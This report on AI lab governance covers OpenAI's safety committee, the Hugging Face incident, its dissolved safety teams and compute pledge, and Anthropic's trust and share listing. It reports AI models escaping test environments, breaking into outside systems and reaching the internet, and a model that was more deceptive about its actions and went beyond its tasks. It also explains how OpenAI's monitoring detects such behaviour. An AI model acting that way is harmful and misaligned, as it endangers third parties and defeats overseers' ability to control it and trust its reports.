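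### The safety powers that became binding

Both attorneys general made their consent conditional on written commitments. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The two documents have largely the same safety terms. In the table, "the company" means the new PBC, and Class N shares are the special shares through which the Foundation controls it.

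| Power | What OpenAI agreed to | How OpenAI can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests | By amending the company's charter, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Approval right | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | By amending the contract, with prompt delivery of material changes to California |
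| Power to halt releases | The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | With advance notice to California |
| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | With 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents to a cut in these rights |
| Separate chair | The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings | No separate procedure |

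Management cannot cancel California's agreement as it could a company policy. The agreement ends only if the attorney general and OpenAI both consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It applies only to those two parties, so an employee who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the state but cannot sue under it. It also sets no penalty for a breach. Both attorneys general can separately act against the Foundation's directors under charity law. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

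The safety committee's power to halt releases is the clearest formal restraint on OpenAI, but the wording may allow OpenAI to weaken it. Under paragraph 11 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice, the committee "has and will continue to have" this power. The paragraph also requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but doesn't require his consent. If OpenAI gave notice and then weakened the power, the state could argue that OpenAI had broken its commitment to preserve it. OpenAI could respond that the notice requirement would be pointless if no changes were allowed. Notice would at least give the attorney general time to go to court.

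The Foundation's board could also give up its Class N shares, which would end its power to appoint directors and its right to approve charter changes. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, but the agreement leaves the decision to the board.

When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people decided what the company would ask for and whether the Foundation would approve it. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. Anthropic instead lets outside trustees elect directors. At OpenAI, shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

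Most of these powers depend on the phrase "safety and security," and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it covers. The committee's authority rests on the September 2024 written consent and on the contract with the company. In September 2026, almost a year after the deal, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish both documents. The Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival is even less secure. The company must publish the Charter and use its principles, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the group thinks it would have to be there to be legally binding.

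### How the committee has used its powers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI's restructuring deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious exception was the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

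Kolter has since provided better evidence against Weissman's view. Testifying under oath in Musk's case in May 2026, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. The public does not know which models he meant, why the committee wanted more time or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked the company to give up much.

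The committee's best-defined power is to stop a release, but most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also oversees safety in development, so it could probably have demanded better isolation or monitoring for the tests if it had known about the problems. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the directors about the warning signs that staff saw in May and June. OpenAI gave the directors a role only after the incident, when it announced that the committee would oversee the investigation.

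Directors with other jobs need staff to find such problems for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That was an odd description of a nonprofit that can veto a release, but he was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the committee's role.

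If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's board shares the blame with OpenAI's managers. The California agreement requires the company to provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the directors could have insisted on a full-time staff for the committee.

The committee's judgement matters more when OpenAI's written rules fall behind its models. OpenAI had promised to review its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, at least once a year, but had last updated it in April 2025. It had also intended to specify safeguards for the most dangerous class of models before building one. By September 2026 it had classed a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical hacking ability, but had not specified those safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it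 would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Until the update, the committee had no published standard for such a model and had to rely on its own view of what was safe enough.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He still advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but recuses himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

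Christiano used the announcement to warn that "alignment remains a difficult technical problem" and that rapid progress in AI had made the committee's job more important and harder than ever. Taylor praised his technical judgement, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably have chosen someone else. But he is just one member, and his expertise will help only if OpenAI's staff bring problems to the committee. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October later wrote to the committee.

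Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Christiano is joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. This matters because Delaware and California both required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. If the Foundation's version is right, Christiano meets Delaware's condition. California's condition specifies a "current" director, which read strictly could mean someone who was already on the board when OpenAI signed, though the rule's purpose seems to be the same.

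### Musk's and California's lawsuits

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors never considered whether his accusations were true (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. California had declined to join his case in 2025, partly because he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

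The trial put much evidence about OpenAI's governance on the public record. More than fifty labour, charitable and civic groups cited this evidence in May 2026 when they urged Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The Hugging Face incident occurred two months later. Bonta opened a formal investigation into it in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September.

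California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

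The lawsuit rests on two general laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and makes no separate claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. These laws are probably easier to use than the agreement, because the state can show that OpenAI misled the public by comparing the company's statements with what happened in its tests. Showing a breach of the mission-only rule would require evidence of what directors considered in making a decision.

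The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant alongside the company, so in the state's view the body responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety shares responsibility for the failure. In its complaint, the state also quotes a warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to argue that better controls are urgent, although the warning did not bind OpenAI to anything when they made it.

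OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since July, and promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

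As of December 2026, the Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano sits on, can still halt a release. The two attorneys general can enforce these arrangements, but no court has yet ruled on what the arrangements require of OpenAI.

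## OpenAI's safety teams and the promised computing power

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it relies on company staff to find out whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety work on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment and pledged it computing power. The team was to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

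OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that the company needed new methods because it trained its models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. Its Superalignment team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on a very large scale. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. The researchers would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their methods caught them. This work needs a lot of computing power, or compute.

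### How much OpenAI promised

In its announcement, OpenAI first dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort and further down added "over the next four years", but it gave no yearly amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The share could have been 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

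The difference is large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then tripled every year. OpenAI could do 100 units of work in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000.

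| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

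OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", which rules out the reading in the last row. Press reports often suggest that reading by shortening the pledge to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The most generous reading that fits the wording comes to about 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years, and less than 1% by the fourth year.

OpenAI also pledged the computing power to alignment work, not only to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count alignment work anywhere in the company towards the 20%.

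### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it. All of the sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reset the team's compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

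Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the November 2023 crisis, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages began in the team's first days, in which case the dispute over Altman cannot fully explain them.

Leike confirmed part of this publicly. He resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team and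 moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. The team had published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

In their reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep improving to match each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make later models safe. The Superalignment team had been created to prepare for those later models.

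In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If that means a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, it fits only the third row of the table. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not broken its promise by May 2024, since it had three more years to provide the rest. This is hard to believe, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute later would hardly have disbanded the team waiting for it. OpenAI very probably broke the promise as its own researchers understood it. Outsiders cannot prove that it broke the promise as written, however, because it had set no timetable and no method of measurement.

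### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years. One of them, AGI Readiness, studied whether the company and the world were prepared to handle AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, and the company divided his team among other groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He was much less critical of the company than Leike, and said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and work independently.

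OpenAI offered the team's members other jobs. But Campbell, a former member, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she saw no opening that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Altman had announced on 25 September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The team had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, but its purpose seems very different from research on controlling superintelligence. By February 2026 OpenAI had moved all seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

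### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team lasted longer, probably because OpenAI needed its work for every major release. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to test new models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down around March 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said at the time that several teams shared the preparedness work.

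In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new technical head of its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes Altman saying the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight".

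Scandinaro held the role for about five months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

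The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which separate people lead the work on each danger and Scandinaro now studies the implications of self-improving AI. They differ on whether this still amounts to a team. OpenAI had spread the work out in a similar way in spring 2025, then decided within a year that it needed a head of Preparedness again, which suggests that the earlier arrangement had lacked something.

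OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets California and European Union law, also lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. OpenAI has promised to keep the document up to date, so it should correct it if nobody now holds that post.

### Safety under research

The changes to Preparedness were part of a larger reorganisation. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded from research and alignment to include safety, under the title "VP of Research and Safety". Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

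Other safety leaders left in the same period. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the internal group that advises on releases, left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. By one count, twelve executives had left OpenAI that year, and not only from safety roles. But safety work depends heavily on people who remember why a rule exists and can insist on it, so turnover probably does more damage there than in most departments.

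### The Preparedness Framework

A written policy can preserve a team's methods when the team keeps changing. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company scored each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. The board could veto these decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

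The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send a report on the model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report must show that its safeguards are good enough. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by the board's safety committee.

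In its rewritten Preparedness Framework, OpenAI considers the harm a malicious user could do with a model separately from the harm a misaligned model could do by itself, but it gave most abilities linked to misalignment a lower priority. It tracks hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, with thresholds for each. It put long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards into "Research Categories", which have no thresholds and only "potential" responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that only the hacking category triggers safeguards against misalignment, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". A year later, Google DeepMind similarly moved its stealth threshold to a lower tier.

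The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability of that kind and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new version and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

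The reasoning behind the clause works fairly well for misuse. If a terrorist can already get dangerous advice from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding the same advice. The reasoning works much less well for misalignment, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer, and a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger. The condition about overall risk could prevent OpenAI from using the clause then, but OpenAI would judge whether that condition is met. Companies could also lower their standards one after another, each staying slightly more careful than the worst. OpenAI's rules do at least forbid it from using the clause secretly.

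### What happened when a model came close to Critical

OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI still had not specified them on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking.

OpenAI slowed development but did not halt it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A significant number of Astra workloads also stayed paused, while other training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security rules. The Framework requires extra safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, which weakens any defense that its evidence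 about Astra was preliminary. By October, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The threshold probably affected OpenAI's actions, since the company applied its strictest security to Astra because of the Critical finding. But OpenAI replaced the written rule with one it designed during the emergency. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the Framework dated back to 2023.

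### Whether the work outlived the teams

Some of Superalignment's plan has survived in practice. In 2023 the team wanted AI systems to help check other AI systems and automated tools to search a model's internals for problems. OpenAI's monitoring now does both. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that examine its reasoning and actions. By October 2026 this system covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of the coding tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

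When OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In a real breach in September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because engineers can more easily build a system that catches an attack when they already know how it unfolded.

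OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a different total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute runs monitored models. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would take 2% of the total. This compute is also used to monitor current models, whereas Superalignment was meant to research how to control much stronger ones.

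There is less evidence about that longer-term research. OpenAI said in August that it was increasing the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act, but gave no amount. In May it declined to comment to TechCrunch on its current approach to AGI alignment. When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may simply not have recognised the term, but it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would have given the same answer in July 2023.

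There is no public count of how many people at OpenAI now work on safety. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety across the leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Because this is a guess about several companies combined, it cannot establish whether OpenAI has more safety staff than it had in 2023.

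### Independence and influence

Chen argued for putting safety under research because safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to WIRED, he also told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. A separate team that sees a model only at the end has little time to find problems, and the people it warns may no longer want to change anything. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

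Critics answer that a safety team within research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese is responsible both for research progress and for the staff who might need to stop it. OpenAI's 29 September guidelines call for senior leaders to approve major training runs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists those leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Two of the three lead research, and the head of safety reports to a research executive. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list.

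Events since July support Chen more than his critics might have expected. In August, Glaese told reporters that blocked workloads would stay blocked for "as long as it takes" to meet the new safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In October, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking the user. Superalignment, by contrast, had its own name and the chief scientist as a leader, but could not get the compute it was promised.

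But the Hugging Face incident and the investigations that followed gave every executive a reason to be careful, so the new structure may deserve little of the credit. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and Altman described the cancellation as normal business because the new model would not have been good for users. A harder test of the structure would be a model that customers would love and only the safety staff distrusted.

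In such a case, the outcome would depend on whether someone whose main job is safety can refuse, and whether anyone who overrules them must account for doing so. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But it states only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, a weaker role than the group had in the 2025 Framework.

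As of December 2026, OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams no longer exist, and its remaining safety teams, including whatever is left of Preparedness, work under its research leadership. The four-year compute pledge runs until July 2027.

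## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Safety staff can stop a release only if someone more senior backs them, and in most companies the people at the top answer to shareholders. Anthropic's founders tried to change that. All seven had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of its Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and organised it as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

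In 2023 Anthropic explained why it thought being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. The law allows a PBC's directors to consider the public interest, but it does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to put that interest first. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so a director who delays a profitable product for safety may lose the seat. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five outsiders with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose most of its board. It announced the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the trust was not a reaction to that crisis.

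### How the trust works

1. The trust holds a special class of shares, called Class T. These shares pay nothing and the trustees cannot sell them, so the trustees do not gain or lose money when Anthropic's value changes.
2. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
3. The trustees use the Class T shares to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the 2023 plan the number would grow in stages, until the trust elected a majority by September 2027.
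4. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees also advise the board and management, and Anthropic consults them on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.
5. A large enough majority of shareholders can change or end the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The fifth step is the hardest to establish. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called loops, examined the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal document, as it stood in early October. The certificate gives shareholders no way to override the trust, and it allows Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agrees. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might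 restrict whom the trust can appoint.

### The directors it has elected

The trust's first director was Jay Kreps, a software executive who joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House, joined in early 2026. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

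On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. His appointment gave the trust's directors a majority, almost a year and a half ahead of the deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it now elected a majority.

The majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, possibly because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not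 have passed a measure that the other three opposed, even if they voted together. The trust lost this power because the trustees left a seat empty, not because Anthropic took it away.

The trust has also had vacancies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees as of late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, was no longer a trustee.

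The trustees are accomplished, but none made a career in AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This matters most when a decision depends on technical evidence, such as evidence about whether a model is hiding its aims in tests, because the trustees would then have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

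### The terms after the share listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Before such an offering, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares. Only Classes A and N give holders a share of the company's profits.

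| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders | One vote per share on general matters, up to 49.9% of the total for the whole class |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats |
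| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of directors who fill four of the seven seats |

The founders' majority is new. Each founder has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, and if most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended the S-1 on 2 November to add its latest financial results and left the trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

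Anthropic also planned for the time after the founders leave. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which slows any takeover by an outsider. Anthropic says its provisions for the end of the Class T share are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

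A condition on the seventh board seat weakens the trust's majority. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee. Anthropic promised the trust a majority in 2023, and loops' summary of the September certificate doesn't mention the condition, so the condition seems to have come with the listing.

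Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, and it has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. This has helped the founders gain a say over the trust's nominee.

The override has changed too, or at least Anthropic has described it more fully. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that ranked Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but stressed that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust with employees' support. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more voting power to employees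 who have given up some of their own gains, although the charities also receive more when the share price rises.

### What Anthropic warns investors about

An S-1 must list the risks of buying the shares, and several of the risks in Anthropic's S-1 concern its governance. Holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote or the election of directors. Decisions may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic may also delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission.

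Other warnings are that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could block an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. Anthropic said the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Such defensive warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 as a whole played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. The warnings may still help a board that wants to delay a product, because investors who bought shares after reading them will find it harder to complain that nobody told them.

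### The critics and the replies

Secrecy is the complaint that Anthropic could most easily fix. The company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so loops argues that the public has an interest in knowing who controls it and on what terms. Outsiders cannot read the trust agreement, so they can only guess how large a majority could remove the trustees' powers. Anthropic has disclosed much more about its share classes since it filed the S-1, but it did so when securities law required it, three years after it created the trust.

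Corporate lawyers have defended the design as a modest extension of familiar law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation with a special class of shares added. The trustees are legally required to use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission. Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

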